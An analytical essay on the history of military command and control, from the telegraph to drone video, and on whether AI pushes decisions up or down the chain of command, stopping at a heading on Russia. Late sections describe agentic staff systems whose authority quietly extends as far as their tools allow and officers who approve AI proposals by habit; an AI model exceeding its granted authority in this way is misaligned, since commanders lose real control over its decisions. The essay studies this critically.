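The electric telegraph reached a major war front in 1855, when a cable under the Black Sea connected the Crimea with Paris and London. In May, telegraphed instructions from Napoleon III led the French commander, François Canrobert, to recall ships already on their way to attack the port of Kerch. Canrobert gave up the command later that month.

Moltke pitied any commander with a telegraph wire at his back, because he thought hourly supervision from the capital would put an end to quick and bold decisions. In the 1866 war against Austria, he stayed in Berlin until the end of June and directed the Prussian armies by wire, but he sent his directives to the army commanders and let them move their own corps. This is consistent with Auftragstaktik, but also with the limits of the equipment, since the wires could not keep up with marching troops. On the night before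 the decisive battle of Königgrätz, an officer had to ride to the Second Army with the order that brought it onto the field.

Under the British Army's regulations before the First World War, superiors were also supposed to leave the method to the officer on the spot. On the Somme in July 1916, the army's generals issued long, detailed plans and waited beside telephones. The cables stopped at the British front line, so runners carried messages beyond it, and many died on the way. The generals centralized despite the regulations, partly because they thought their hastily trained volunteers could not manage anything more flexible.

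Radio let commanders communicate without a cable. Simonetti and Tripodi (2020), in *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, credit the German army with quickly seeing that radio could spread orders, share information and coordinate different arms over a large battlefield. In May 1940, radio let Guderian lead from a vehicle near the front, but it also let his superiors listen in. After they halted the advance on May 17 and then permitted only a "reconnaissance in force", Guderian had a telephone wire laid to his forward post so that the high command's intercept units could not overhear his orders.

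From December 1941, Hitler increasingly used radio, telephone and teleprinter to forbid withdrawals hundreds of kilometers away. Sigg found that at lower levels of command, radios helped senior officers supervise their juniors closely. Within about two years, the same army had used radio both to free its commanders and to restrain them. That is too short a time for a change in its officers' training and habits to explain the difference. Changes in what Hitler wanted and in how the war was going explain it better.

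The number of radios an army had does not establish who made its decisions. Many Soviet tanks in 1941 had no radio, and their crews followed the company commander's signal flags. That is consistent with centralized control, but Soviet factories also could not make enough sets. Many ordinary German tanks in 1940 had only a receiver, so their crews could hear orders but not answer.

### Van Creveld on Vietnam

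The Israeli historian Martin van Creveld's *Command in War* (1985) starts from the premise that an organization with less information than a task requires can either increase its capacity to gather and process information, or change the task and its own structure so that it needs less. An army can take the second approach by splitting a force into self-contained units that can act without constant reports. Van Creveld argues that armies have usually done better with this approach, and treats the American war in Vietnam as a case of the first taken too far.

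His most vivid example is the helicopter. A company commander in a firefight might have the battalion commander circling overhead, the brigade commander above that and the division commander higher still. All three had radios and wanted to know what was happening, so the company commander had to answer their questions while fighting. They could see enough from the air to give orders, but not enough to know what it was like under the trees.

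A similar problem arose in headquarters. American forces had far more radios, telephone circuits and computers than in earlier wars, so staffs asked for more reports. The volume slowed urgent messages, so users marked more messages as urgent, which made the label useless. Headquarters then asked for more circuits. Van Creveld calls this an information pathology, because each attempt to fix a shortage of information increased the demand for it.

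American doctrine would not have predicted this. The Army's 1962 field manual, quoted in a RallyPoint (2016) post, already said that modern war required decentralization and a high degree of individual initiative. The Army's actual habits are a better predictor, since officers had complained of oversupervision throughout the 1950s. On that reading, the helicopter amplified an existing culture, as the theory predicts.

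But conditions in Vietnam also made overcontrol unusually easy. The enemy in the South had few weapons that could drive off a helicopter circling at a safe height. Officers often commanded a battalion for only about six months, so they had little time to learn which juniors they could trust and strong reasons to want visible results. Van Creveld shows convincingly that more information did not produce better command, but he cannot show how much of the overcontrol came from culture, because no army with a different culture fought the same war with the same helicopters.

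### Soviet cybernetics and the first automated control systems

Soviet reference works of the early 1950s denounced cybernetics as a bourgeois pseudoscience. After Stalin's death, military engineers who needed computers for missiles and air defense helped to rehabilitate it. Its central idea is that a controller measures the state of a system, compares it with the desired state, issues a correction and measures again. In an army, the headquarters is the controller and reports from the troops are the feedback. The idea appealed to the Soviet army, which already spoke of troop control.

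Air defense was the first field in which the Soviets could build this loop with machines. In the systems that entered service from around 1960, such as Vozdukh-1, the work went roughly as follows:

1. Radar crews measured the distance, direction and height of each aircraft. Successive readings gave its course and speed.
2. The command post combined the tracks, and a computer worked out which fighters or missile batteries could reach each target and when.
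3. The commander received a display of the tracks with the results of these calculations, and assigned a weapon to each target.
4. The system passed target data to the chosen missile battery, or sent course, height and speed instructions over a data link to instruments in the fighter's cockpit.

In a hypothetical case, a bomber flies at 15 kilometers a minute toward a missile battery with a range of 40 kilometers, and the battery's crew needs four minutes to get ready. The bomber covers 60 kilometers in that time, so to be ready when the bomber comes into range, the battery must receive its order by the time the bomber is 100 kilometers away. If radar first detects the bomber at 240 kilometers, the commander has just over nine minutes to choose a battery.

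The four minutes are a norm. Soviet staffs already used such norms, and a programmer could enter them into the machine as constants, which is why rule-based systems suited the Soviet army so well. Relying on norms also made the systems fragile. If the crew took six minutes, the computer's answer was wrong, and a commander who saw only the display might not find out until too late.

The U.S. Air Force, however, built a very similar system, SAGE, which began operating in 1958. It fed radar data into large computers at regional centers and sent steering signals to interceptors. Two countries with very different military traditions automated the same task in much the same way. Lindsay's theory explains this better than command culture does, because air defense has a clear goal, measurable targets and a short list of possible responses.

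Ground combat had none of these advantages. Manevr, a Soviet field system for armies and divisions, entered service only in the early 1980s. Staff officers in command vehicles entered coded reports on their units' position, strength, fuel and ammunition. The computers could help calculate march schedules and the correlation of forces, and the system sent orders in standard formats. Much of the information about the enemy still came from people's reports, which could be late or wrong, and no sensor measured an enemy commander's intentions. In *Concept, Algorithm, Decision* (1972), the Soviet military theorists Druzhinin and Kontorov therefore wanted machines to support a commander's reasoning but left the basic idea of an operation to the human.

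Soviet institutions also resisted some centralizing technology when it meant sharing control with another bureaucracy. In 1959 Anatoly Kitov, a colonel who ran the Defense Ministry's first computing center, proposed a national computer network that the armed forces would share with civilian economic planners. His plan also included criticism of the ministry's slow progress. The ministry rejected it, and Kitov lost his job and his party membership.

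### Three routes to the revolution in military affairs

The most direct attempt to explain military innovation by culture is Adamsky's *The Culture of Military Innovation* (2010), which concerns precision weapons. From the 1970s, guided missiles, better sensors and computers made it possible to find and hit targets far behind the front. Adamsky examines why the Soviet Union, the United States and Israel came by such different routes to the idea of a revolution in military affairs. In the sense that became popular in the 1990s, this is a change so deep that armies must rethink their organization and doctrine as well as buy new equipment.

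Adamsky starts with how people communicate, which is indirectly and with reliance on shared background in high-context cultures, and explicitly in low-context ones. High-context societies also tend to focus on many things at once, put the group before the individual and accept large differences in power. Low-context societies tend to do the opposite. Adamsky argues that the high-context pattern encourages holistic thinking, which looks for relationships and contradictions across a whole situation, while the low-context pattern encourages analytical thinking, which takes a problem apart and deals with one piece at a time. Holistic thinkers should be quicker to notice that several separate inventions add up to a new kind of war.

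The Soviets had the theory first, in the mid-1970s according to *The Soviet Military-Technical Revolution*, the book's chapter on Moscow. Under Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, who became chief of the General Staff in 1977, Soviet officers developed the reconnaissance-strike complex, which would link sensors, long-range weapons and automated command so that forces could destroy a target soon after detecting it. They tested these ideas in large exercises in the early 1980s. But Ogarkov fell out with the defense minister and lost his post in 1984, the economy could not supply the equipment, and Soviet forces in Afghanistan managed to link reconnaissance, command and fire only in marginal, local operations.

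The Americans had the technology first. In 1978 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, combined its work on sensors and guided weapons in a project called Assault Breaker. According to *The Impact of Cultural Factors on the US Revolution in Military Affairs*, most American officials saw the results as better weapons for the existing kind of war. The CIA was translating Soviet writings on the subject and understood them well, but predicted only gradual improvement. The idea of a revolution in warfare took hold after Andrew Marshall, who ran the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, promoted it in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Adamsky links this delay to an American preference for practical, measurable problems, which had also led officials to measure progress in Vietnam by body counts.

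Israel used the weapons before it had a theory of how to use them. In June 1982 its air force destroyed 19 Syrian missile batteries in Lebanon's Bekaa Valley in two hours without losing an aircraft. Drones and airborne radar supplied a live picture, and commanders passed targets to the attacking units in real time. *The Israeli Revolution in Military Affairs* describes the result as a gigantic reconnaissance-strike complex of the kind the Soviets had only written about. The Israeli army changed very little afterward and began to develop a theory only in the 1990s, when a small institute of retired generals and academics drew on Soviet and American ideas.

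The sequence is striking, but several parts of the explanation are weak. The historian Azar Gat points out that NATO and the U.S. Army were designing doctrines around the new weapons at about the same time the Soviets were theorizing. Adamsky accepts the dates but replies that these doctrines treated the weapons as a way to do familiar things better. The American contribution therefore counts as late only if theory means recognizing a military revolution. It is also uncertain whether there was one. E-International Relations' *Review* of a later collection that Adamsky co-edited calls it an anticipated innovation, not yet fully proven against a capable opponent.

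Farley (2010), in *Sunday Book Review*, doubts that the framework could have predicted the outcomes it explains, and finds the Israeli case confusing. The Israeli army is credited with adopting the new ideas, but its poor performance in Lebanon in 2006 is attributed to internal disagreement about them. National culture is also a crude explanation for arguments among a few dozen specialists, since Marshall's staff were Americans too and understood the Soviet idea well.

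Ideology offers a simpler reason for the Soviet lead. Puranen and Kukkola (2025) explain in *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare* that Marxist doctrine taught Soviet officers to trace changes in war to changes in technology and the means of production. Having already identified two revolutions, based on mechanization and nuclear weapons, officers trained this way would look for a third whatever their cognitive style.

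Adamsky's theory is mainly about who has new ideas, but it bears on command because he claims that high-context cultures are less inclined to delegate. Soviet theorists expected the new technology to allow more control from the center, as command culture would predict. But their plans also included operational maneuver groups, reinforced armored divisions that would break into NATO's rear and operate there autonomously. These groups continued the Soviet pattern of initiative at higher echelons, updated for precision weapons. The Soviet Union never fielded the full system, so nobody can say whether its commanders would have used it as their theorists expected.

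The Bekaa Valley operation is harder to explain by command culture. Israel was known for giving junior officers great freedom, but its most advanced operation ran sensors, headquarters and aircraft as one tightly coordinated system because the task required it. Even the freedom may have had a practical origin. Edward Luttwak and Eitan Shamir, cited in the Washington Free Beacon's *Israel's Motion Offense*, attribute the large responsibilities of low-ranking Israeli officers to a chronic shortage of senior ones.

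### Scoring American technology from 1989 to 1993

A comparison of several technologies within one army holds national culture roughly constant. Berntsen, Hürlimann and Kern (2026) made such a comparison in *Emerging Disruptive Technologies And Mission Command Principles*, which covers American forces between 1989 and 1993 and concentrates on battalions and smaller units. They selected doctrines, technical advances and named operations as key events and scored them on both doctrine and practice. A score of +1 meant an event supported the principles of mission command, -1 that it worked against them, and 0 that it did neither. They then added up the scores over time.

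The study covered four technologies. GPS let units navigate precisely in a desert without landmarks. Night-vision and thermal sights let them fight day and night. SINCGARS radios, which hop between frequencies to resist jamming and interception, kept units in contact but also led superiors to expect an answer at any moment. The JSTARS radar aircraft gave commanders a nearly live picture of enemy movements.

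Berntsen and colleagues found that tactical tools mostly supported mission command, while network-level systems were associated with weaker trust between echelons. This is plausible, because a platoon leader with GPS is more competent and needs less help, while a general with a radar picture sees things the platoon leader can't and may mistake that for a better understanding of the platoon's situation. If the finding is right, the same culture produced opposite results with different equipment, so a forecast based on culture alone would have been wrong for one kind of equipment or the other.

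The totals are less reliable than they look because they give every event equal weight. In an invented example, GPS scores +1, night sights score +1, and a headquarters that overrules a battalion because of its radar picture scores -1. The total of +1 suggests a modest gain for mission command, even if the overruled decision mattered most in the battle. The total also depends on which events the researchers chose, and a different selection could reverse it. Berntsen and colleagues scored the period against the seven principles in the Army's current manual, but the Army did not adopt the term mission command until 2003, and officers in 1991 were not trying to meet that standard.

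The study also describes the Army's 1993 field manual, which defined commander's intent, as consistent with the pattern. But the official history by TRADOC, the Army's doctrine command, places the revision in the context of the strategic shift after the Cold War and the experience of the Gulf War. The Army had just lost its main enemy, so it would probably have revised the manual regardless of which radios it had.

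The Gulf War shows how much practice could vary within one force. The Strategy Bridge's *The Myth of Mission Command* criticizes the Army's VII Corps and its superiors for rigidly following the planned lines of movement during the wheel into Iraq, which pushed the Republican Guard out of the trap and left it able to fight again. In the air, a single commander assigned most missions through a daily central order. Yet the 7440th Composite Wing, which attacked northern Iraq, planned its own strike packages four to seven days ahead based on its commander's intent, according to Air University's *November Doctrine Paragon Mission Command and Mission Type Orders*. The wing and the central planners were in the same air force and had the same broad doctrine, but the wing had a separate area to attack and its own planning staff, so it could work independently without interfering with other units.

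### Generals and drone video

In 2003, units that moved fast could still limit their headquarters' control. The Strategy Bridge reports that during the advance on Baghdad, Buford Blount's 3rd Infantry Division was about 24 hours ahead of what its superiors knew about the situation. Once the invasion turned into an occupation, large staffs oversaw units as small as platoons through detailed orders. Conditions now resembled those in Vietnam, because American forces stayed in place, had good communications and faced an enemy that could not shoot down most of their drones.

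Video from Predator drones let a general watch a single house from another country. In *Tactical Generals* (2009), the political scientist P. W. Singer describes a four-star general who watched this footage for two hours, decided that a compound was a legitimate target, ordered the strike and even chose the size of the bomb. StrategyPage's *Leadership* (2016) dates the problem of remote intervention by senior officers in Washington to 2004, when the Joint Chiefs of Staff acquired a Pentagon center from which they could observe, and sometimes control, forces anywhere in the world. American law gives the Joint Chiefs no command over forces in the field, so any such control would have depended on the technology rather than on formal decision rights.

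StrategyPage blames a change of generation, since the generals of the 2000s had not been platoon leaders in Vietnam and had never suffered from micromanagement themselves. This is one website's opinion, but it suggests how technology can alter a command culture when a new generation has to relearn the restraint its predecessors learned from bad experience. Simonetti and Tripodi put more blame on the systems. They argue that armies that profess mission command have built networks for detailed control from distant headquarters, and that such networks can turn a commander from a coach into a chess player.

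Troops on the ground also received the video. After the first months in Afghanistan, the U.S. military developed ROVER, a portable receiver that let them watch pictures from the aircraft above them. Soldiers and generals could then see the same house, but the kind of strike determined who made the decision. Troops under fire could often get air support without asking a general. Much more senior people decided on planned attacks that might kill civilians. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, commanders needed the defense secretary's approval if they expected more than 30 civilian deaths. Political leaders had set that threshold because of the consequences they would face for a mistake, and a mission-command tradition among the officers did not change it.

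## Does AI move decisions up or down the chain of command?

Moltke left decisions to subordinates partly because headquarters was slow. Radio and video later sped up reports and orders, but staff still had to interpret the reports. AI speeds up that work, which weakens one of the old reasons to delegate. But AI can also help a captain with a laptop interpret reports faster, so it pushes decisions both up and down the chain of command.

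### What pulls decisions upward

A large headquarters receives more drone video, satellite images and written reports than its staff can look at. AI can sort and label most of this material before a person sees it. Matei and Reed cite public reports that one American system cut the time needed to turn satellite images into strike recommendations from 12 hours to less than a minute. A headquarters that can process reports from 20 battalions can see patterns that no single battalion can. For example, a few trucks in each sector may mean nothing to the battalion that sees them, but may reveal a coming attack when plotted together.

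Hardware also favors centralization, because the most capable models run in data centers. A captain who consults a remote model can still decide alone, but the people who run the server choose what data it holds, who may query it and whose queries get priority when it is busy. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* describes a conflict between the structure of an army's software and the structure of its command, and cites a French Army complaint that centralizing digital tools can slow or discourage subordinates' initiative.

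Simonetti and Tripodi worry that senior officers will also be tempted to micromanage if everyone from the squad to the theater headquarters sees the same live picture. They expect automation to speed up three parts of the OODA loop (observing, orienting and acting) and to leave deciding to humans higher up the chain of command. In a "flash war" that escalates within moments, leaders with scattered forces may prefer to react from one place. They may also treat AI as an all-seeing oracle and stop consulting their staffs. The headquarters that link the theater commander to the fighting units and turn separate battles into a campaign would then have less to do, and leaders might bypass them.

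Simonetti and Tripodi call the search for certainty through technology irreversible, but one of their examples suggests that commanders can resist it. In 1940, the German 7th Panzer Division's superiors lacked the equipment to take away all of its freedom. In 2003, the whole chain of command watched the 1st Marine Division advance into Iraq, and the network would have allowed detailed control, but higher headquarters chose to leave the division's commander considerable autonomy. Command culture should influence whether headquarters show such restraint.

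Their argument about speed also needs an extra step. They quote the Marine general James Cartwright, who predicted in 2007 that future decision cycles would last microseconds. At that speed, neither a theater commander nor a lieutenant could intervene. Someone has to decide beforehand what the machine may do, and that person is likely to be senior, so very fast combat may move decisions up the chain of command.

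### What pushes decisions downward

Some useful AI can run without a data center, including Royce GEO's portable image-recognition software. The firm's founder, Dave Sterling, told Breaking Defense in 2024 that satellite communications once required a 160-pound antenna and three men to carry it, while one person could now manage with a laptop and a Starlink terminal. That person doesn't depend on headquarters but still needs the satellite link to receive images. A drone that carries its own camera and model needs neither headquarters nor a satellite link.

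Centralized control needs hundreds or thousands of working connections, and an enemy can jam, hack or destroy them, or alter the messages they carry. Dean Cheng asks how far anyone would trust communications in which every third message was false. AI can help defend the links by rerouting traffic around a broken relay. Alexander Kott suggests that it could also hold back surveillance video when bandwidth is scarce, to leave room for target coordinates. Headquarters would then stay in contact but receive much less information. A general who receives only coordinates can still assign missiles to targets, but has little basis for overruling the platoon leader who sent the coordinates.

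Large headquarters are also easy to find. A picture in Defense One's *AI is about to reshape command structures* (2025) maps the electronic emissions of an American brigade training at Fort Irwin in California, and the command posts show up bright red. Splitting command posts into smaller ones makes them harder to hit, but ten people cannot plan as much as a hundred unless software does much of the planning. If software can do that, a brigade or battalion may be able to plan operations that previously only a division could.

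### A target in the open for 15 minutes

An invented example shows how these mechanisms interact. A patrol spots an enemy rocket launcher that will stay in the open for 15 minutes. The patrol's commander can decide whether to strike it or can pass the decision to headquarters, which takes the following number of minutes:

| Step | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| The report and images reach headquarters | 4 | 4 |
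| The staff reads and checks the data | 20 | 2 |
| The staff presents the case and a commander decides | 6 | 1 |
| The order reaches the unit that will fire | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 32 | 9 |

Headquarters makes the right decision 85 percent of the time because it knows more about other targets, friendly units and civilians nearby. The local commander is right 60 percent of the time but always decides soon enough. Without AI, headquarters' order arrives 17 minutes after the launcher has left, so delegating the decision works better even though headquarters is right more often.

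With AI, headquarters has six minutes to spare, but only if the communications link works. Its success rate is 85 percent multiplied by the probability that the link works. Headquarters does better than the local commander, who succeeds 60 percent of the time, when that probability exceeds 0.60 ÷ 0.85, or about 71 percent. If the local commander also has an AI tool, which raises the local success rate to 75 percent, the link must work more than 0.75 ÷ 0.85, or about 88 percent, of the time for headquarters to do better.

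Suppose the link works 80 percent of the time, so headquarters succeeds with 68 percent of targets. An army with a limited budget could buy jam-resistant communications that raise the link's reliability to 95 percent. Headquarters would then succeed with 81 percent of targets, far more than a local commander without AI. If the army bought the local AI tool instead, the local commander would succeed with 75 percent, compared with 68 percent for headquarters. Two armies that made different choices could each cite their results as proof that their way of commanding was right, although the results would come from what they had bought.

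Command culture could therefore have its greatest effect before the fighting starts, when officers decide what to invest in. Officers who trust headquarters will want better links and larger central models, while those who trust junior commanders will want better local tools. Wealth could produce the same difference, since a country that already owns many satellites can improve its links cheaply. If enemy jamming leaves the link working only 50 percent of the time, headquarters will succeed less than 43 percent of the time, whatever its officers believe. Better central software cannot fully make up for this, because even a headquarters that never made a mistake would need a link that worked more than 75 percent of the time to beat a local commander with AI.

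AI changes the choice only for targets that stay exposed for 9 to 32 minutes. Headquarters is too slow for targets exposed for less time, even with AI, and fast enough without it for those exposed longer. This range could be much narrower in practice. Matei and Reed cite a simulation by systems-engineering students at the U.S. Military Academy in which AI decision aids cut the time from detecting a target to engaging it from 11.0 to 7.7 minutes. At those speeds, AI would matter only for targets exposed for 7.7 to 11 minutes.

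An army can also combine the two routes by having the local commander decide only if the link to headquarters fails. If the link works 80 percent of the time and the local commander has no AI, this succeeds with 68 + 12 = 80 percent of targets, more than either route alone. But a local commander who has heard nothing after nine minutes has only six left, and must be willing to act without permission. Commanders who normally carry out headquarters' choices may also decide badly for lack of practice. If this lowers their success rate from 60 to 40 percent, the combined rate falls by 4 percentage points when the link works 80 percent of the time, and by 10 points when it works half the time.

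### Judgments made in advance

*Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2020) argues that the kind of judgment a decision requires determines whether it moves up or down the chain of command, whereas the example above treats all decisions alike. The paper starts from the same distinction between prediction and judgment as Lindsay's later work, but applies it to who in an organization decides.

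If people can state in advance what to do in each situation, one judgment can cover thousands of cases. That encourages an organization to concentrate decisions at the top and let machines carry them out. But if the right response depends on details that nobody can list beforehand, someone has to decide what to do about each prediction. Headquarters cannot do this for everyone, so decisions spread through the organization. Goldfarb and Lindsay compare this to medicine. Some diagnoses point to a single treatment, which an AI system's developer could specify for every patient. Diabetes and depression require different treatment for different patients, so it is better to show the prediction to a doctor who knows the case.

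A headquarters could give a base's defenses a standing order to intercept any rocket that will land inside the fence. It would struggle to write an equally complete order for a checkpoint, where soldiers must decide whether an approaching car carries a bomb or a frightened family. Goldfarb and Lindsay borrow the term "strategic corporal" from the Marine general Charles Krulak for a junior leader whose actions can have large political consequences. They expect AI to let these leaders do more, which would make their judgment more important. A corporal would have to judge whether the data behind a prediction was reliable, and might have to reprogram the system when the situation changed.

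Clear instructions are dangerous when data is poor. Goldfarb and Lindsay give the example of a machine with a well-defined goal that mistakes civilians or friendly troops for targets. Centralization makes this worse because a bad rule from headquarters can cause the same error along a whole front, while a corporal's bad judgment usually affects one place. Opponents will also look for gaps in any rule they can work out. If headquarters has authorized strikes on launchers in open fields, the enemy can park its launchers beside clinics. Soldiers on the spot then have to judge each case until headquarters writes a better rule.

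This is the most useful of the general theories because it predicts different outcomes for different decisions in the same army. But it was easier to apply in 2020, when military AI mostly recognized objects and estimated probabilities. A language model that ranks three plans also has to weigh casualties against time and ammunition. If no commander has said how much each should count, the ranking contains a judgment that no officer made. Goldfarb and Lindsay could correctly reply that humans remain responsible for setting those values, but a busy staff may not notice that it hasn't set them.

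### Sending more up than down

Matei and Reed argue that mission command depends on an uneven flow of information, in which units send detailed data up and receive short guidance based on the commander's intent. They reject the idea that everyone should see the same picture, and cite research showing that more information improves decisions only up to a point, after which it makes them worse. A platoon leader with access to every drone feed in the theater might be less able to act than one who sees only the nearest threats.

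Their proposal has two stages. The first, condensation, turns raw video, messages and sensor readings into organized databases that record how people, places and equipment are related. The second, distillation, searches those databases for answers to the commander's most important questions. In their example, the system sends a battalion commander one message instead of 40 separate reports of collapsed bridges. The message warns that the main supply route is compromised and recommends an alternate route within four hours.

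Matei and Reed acknowledge that the full picture could tempt senior leaders to micromanage tactical decisions, and say the aim is to support subordinates' initiative. But their system would give higher headquarters most of the information needed to overrule those subordinates. It would also depend heavily on whoever sets the filter. Suppose one of the 40 bridge reports says that light vehicles can still cross a damaged bridge, but the summary omits this and recommends a detour. A battalion commander with only light vehicles would want to know about that bridge. To preserve that commander's freedom, the system would have to let the battalion read the reports behind the summary and change what the filter passes on.

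This conflicts with mission command's principle of shared understanding, which requires subordinates to know something beyond their immediate task. A company that knows why its neighbor has stopped can adjust without an order, but one that receives only its own guidance has to wait for a new message. Matei and Reed are probably right that most soldiers need less data than modern networks can give them. But deciding what they can do without takes judgment, and the need for a particular piece of information may become clear only after the plan has failed.

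### Smaller staffs

Benjamin Jensen, a scholar at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) and an Army reserve officer, makes the main case that AI will let armies shrink their headquarters. Modern staffs still resemble Napoleon's, with separate sections for subjects such as personnel, intelligence and operations. In Defense One, Jensen argues that these staffs have kept adding people to handle air, space and information warfare, and that the resulting coordination problems threaten mission command. AI agents, programs that pursue a goal through many steps, could read doctrine, draft plans and update estimates, letting fewer officers consider more options.

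Jensen and Strohmeyer (2025), in *Rethink Napoleonic Staff*, compare three designs:

- A Networked Staff keeps the traditional sections but gives each its own agent. The intelligence agent might predict the enemy's moves and pass them to the artillery agent, which checks possible targets against the ammunition available. The design is fragile if the links between agents break.
- A Relational Staff replaces most of the sections with competing teams of agents. One team could plan a defense while another planned an early attack to disrupt the enemy, and the commander would choose between them. It relies heavily on a commander who knows which questions to ask.
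- An Adaptive Staff plans continuously. A small human staff works with a planning agent, and other agents adjust the plan as supplies, readiness and enemy movements change.

The Adaptive Staff came out best in scenarios based on a Chinese blockade, missile campaign and island landing. Officers helped to develop the designs in three workshops, and then ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude evaluated them. The result shows that three language models rated the design highest on paper, but it was not tested in a real headquarters. Jensen and Strohmeyer themselves ask for a long program of experiments. Their summary of the project, *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, discloses that the Pentagon's AI office supported the research and that Strohmeyer works for Scale AI, which supplies AI to the U.S. military. These ties don't make the argument wrong, but they are another reason for independent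 tests.

An April 2026 article published by the Modern War Institute describes a less ambitious example. Twelve hours into a planning cycle, an officer spent 20 minutes describing a defensive operation aloud while intelligence and artillery specialists added details. Half an hour later, an AI tool had turned the transcript into a first draft of a brigade order. The tool saved a lot of writing, but it worked from a plan that people had already spent hours thinking through.

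In *AI Command and Staff*, Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) doubt that language models are reliable enough to justify reorganizing staffs. They describe a game at the U.S. Army War College in July 2025 in which a team asked Scale AI's Donovan system for a plan. The plan did not account for resource limits, and the players noticed only after 30 minutes. One still defended it because "the machine said it was okay." In another exercise that month, about a Chinese cyberattack, the system never mentioned Taiwan. The students hadn't either, so the system failed to catch their mistake rather than introducing a new one.

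Wilcox and Metcalf call this evidence anecdotal. They also conclude that generative AI is inherently unable to reason about situations without precedent, but two classroom games are far too little evidence for that. In the July 18 game, Donovan was running GPT-4o, a model well behind those available by late 2026, so its planning errors are a poor guide to current systems. The player's deference is more likely to remain a problem, because people have more reason to defer to a system as it improves.

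Even if the technology works, a smaller staff need not lead to more delegation. An army could use agents to give a brigade the planning capacity of a division, or it could abolish its divisions and use agents to help a theater commander direct every brigade personally. The Relational Staff could suit a commander who wanted to make every important choice. Jensen and Strohmeyer also warn that decentralized agents can work at cross purposes without a common command logic, and some headquarters would have to set that logic.

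Goldfarb and Lindsay question whether staffs will shrink, because headquarters grew as surveillance technology improved and they expect faster, more precise operations to require more coordination. Van Creveld found something similar in Vietnam, where added communications capacity increased demand for reports. AI agents will reduce the number of staff officers only if commanders do not use all the time saved to request more plans.

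### Decision rights that nobody reassigned

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* argues that AI agents simultaneously change who decides what, who communicates with whom, and who knows what, often without any explicit decision by the organization. The paper takes these three dimensions from David Alberts and Richard Hayes, whose framework uses them to describe any command arrangement. It infers the changes from how the agents work and illustrates them with invented scenarios, so it identifies what could happen rather than how often it does.

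In one scenario, a system tracks units and proposes new assignments for them. It proposes moving a maintenance unit between support areas, and also moving the unit that screens the main attack, an hour before the attack begins. Software may classify both as reassigning a unit, but an experienced staff officer would know that the second needs a senior commander's attention. Unless someone has written that distinction into the system, its authority extends as far as its tools allow. An army that connects the system to the program for sending orders expands that authority, perhaps without telling anyone in the chain of command.

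In another scenario, a system coordinates strategic, operational and tactical headquarters and changes their priorities as the situation develops. New intelligence might justify a change, but the system might also have misinterpreted the commander's intent, and the output could look identical. Each change also gives new tasks to the units below, so an error spreads. Under mission command, a subordinate might also change priorities without asking, but the commander can question that subordinate and remember the answer next time. The army in this scenario has become more centralized because one shared system makes decisions that several headquarters used to make separately, even though no general has taken over anyone else's job.

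Agents can also replace conversations that served an unwritten purpose. Suppose separate agents plan supplies, missile strikes and reconnaissance, and a coordinating program combines the results. Each plan may be sound on its own, but the plans may assume different unit positions or timetables. Staff officers would often have caught such a conflict by talking to one another. A similar problem can arise when a system carries its memory from one watch to the next. If it mixes its earlier inferences with actual sightings, the officer coming on duty cannot tell them apart and may act on a guess from the previous watch.

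Two staffs that give the same AI system the same problem may receive different plans, because small differences early in a long planning process can grow. Shared AI therefore does not necessarily make everyone act alike, which was the worry in *Tolstoy's Complaint*. This might preserve some variety, but neither staff would have chosen it, and it could leave neighboring units with incompatible expectations of each other.

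The shift of decisions from officers to AI is hardest to see when officers approve nearly everything. A system that continuously reassigns units sets the pace at which people must review its proposals, so they have the least time to think when the fighting is most intense. Matei and Reed suggest tracking how often commanders adopt AI recommendations as a sign of their trust. But the paper on agentic systems points out that approval rates rise both when a system becomes more reliable and when approval becomes a habit. It therefore recommends recording which proposals officers reject and why. If they reject a fair number on quiet days and almost none during heavy fighting, the system is probably making the decisions when they matter most, even though officers still approve every order.

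## How have Russia and Ukraine, which share a Soviet inheritance, used AI in command?

The war between Russia and Ukraine comes close to a controlled comparison of two armies. In 1991 both countries inherited Soviet units, regulations and officers who had studied at the same academies. They have fought each other since 2014, and on a vast scale since February 2022, with similar drones and under similar jamming. A lasting difference in how they use AI would have to come from something that changed after 1991, or from differences in size, money and allies.

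If Soviet habits still prevail, we would expect both armies to keep AI at headquarters and use it to supervise subordinates. If Western training gave Ukraine a new command culture after 2014, we would expect Ukrainian battalions to have received AI tools, and the freedom to act on their output, that Russian battalions lack. If battlefield pressure shapes the use of AI more than culture does, we would expect the two armies to become more alike with each year of fighting.

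### Command habits before the full-scale invasion

Russia's intervention in Syria, which began in 2015, suggested that its army might be learning to delegate. Adamsky, who had earlier compared Soviet, American and Israeli military innovation, found more continuity than change in how Russia fought there. The possible exception was a mission command culture emerging at the tactical and operational levels, for which he offered several competing explanations. A two-star general ran the force, which implied that the commander in Syria could make some decisions without coordinating closely with Moscow. But Soviet theater commanders had also had some leeway, so this freedom may not have been new.

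Specialists then argued over whether the army was applying its Syrian experience at home. Russian officials said the large Vostok exercise of 2018 did so. Some observers saw only the usual tight control. Others thought the army may have meant to try real delegation but held back because Chinese troops were taking part and an accident would have been embarrassing. Others found genuine examples, but only in a few small units under tightly controlled conditions. Syria was also an easy place to delegate, since Russia had few ground troops there and could choose which officers to send.

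Russian forces showed little sign of mission command in the invasion of February 2022. Many units learned only days or hours beforehand that they were going to war, so their junior officers had no commander's intent to act on when the plan failed. Russia then lost many of its experienced officers and professional soldiers, and their replacements had less training. Any lessons the army had learned in Syria either stayed with the units that served there or were lost with the people who had learned them. *The Autonomous Conductor?*, published in spring 2026 by the Canadian peace research institute Project Ploughshares, reports that analysts see officers' inability to make timely decisions in individual engagements as one reason Russia turned to new command software.

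In *How Ukraine's War is Reshaping C4ISR for the Modern Battlefield*, Bondar (2025) describes Ukraine's inherited command structure as rigid and so similar to Russia's that in 2014 the Russians could anticipate how Ukrainian forces would respond. Ukraine then adopted NATO standards and reorganized its headquarters into NATO-style staff sections, while American, British and Canadian instructors trained tens of thousands of its soldiers. In 2022 its leaders gave small units and junior officers extensive autonomy because orders from the center could not contain fast Russian advances along a front of more than 1,000 kilometers. Local militias joined the new Territorial Defense Forces and fought with considerable independence.

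The delegation helped Ukraine survive, but it is weak evidence that the army's culture had changed. An army defending such a long front at short notice has to delegate, whatever its habits. Evidence of a new culture would have to come from whether headquarters still left decisions to captains after the front had settled and drones had made it possible to take those decisions back.

### Russia's unfinished control system

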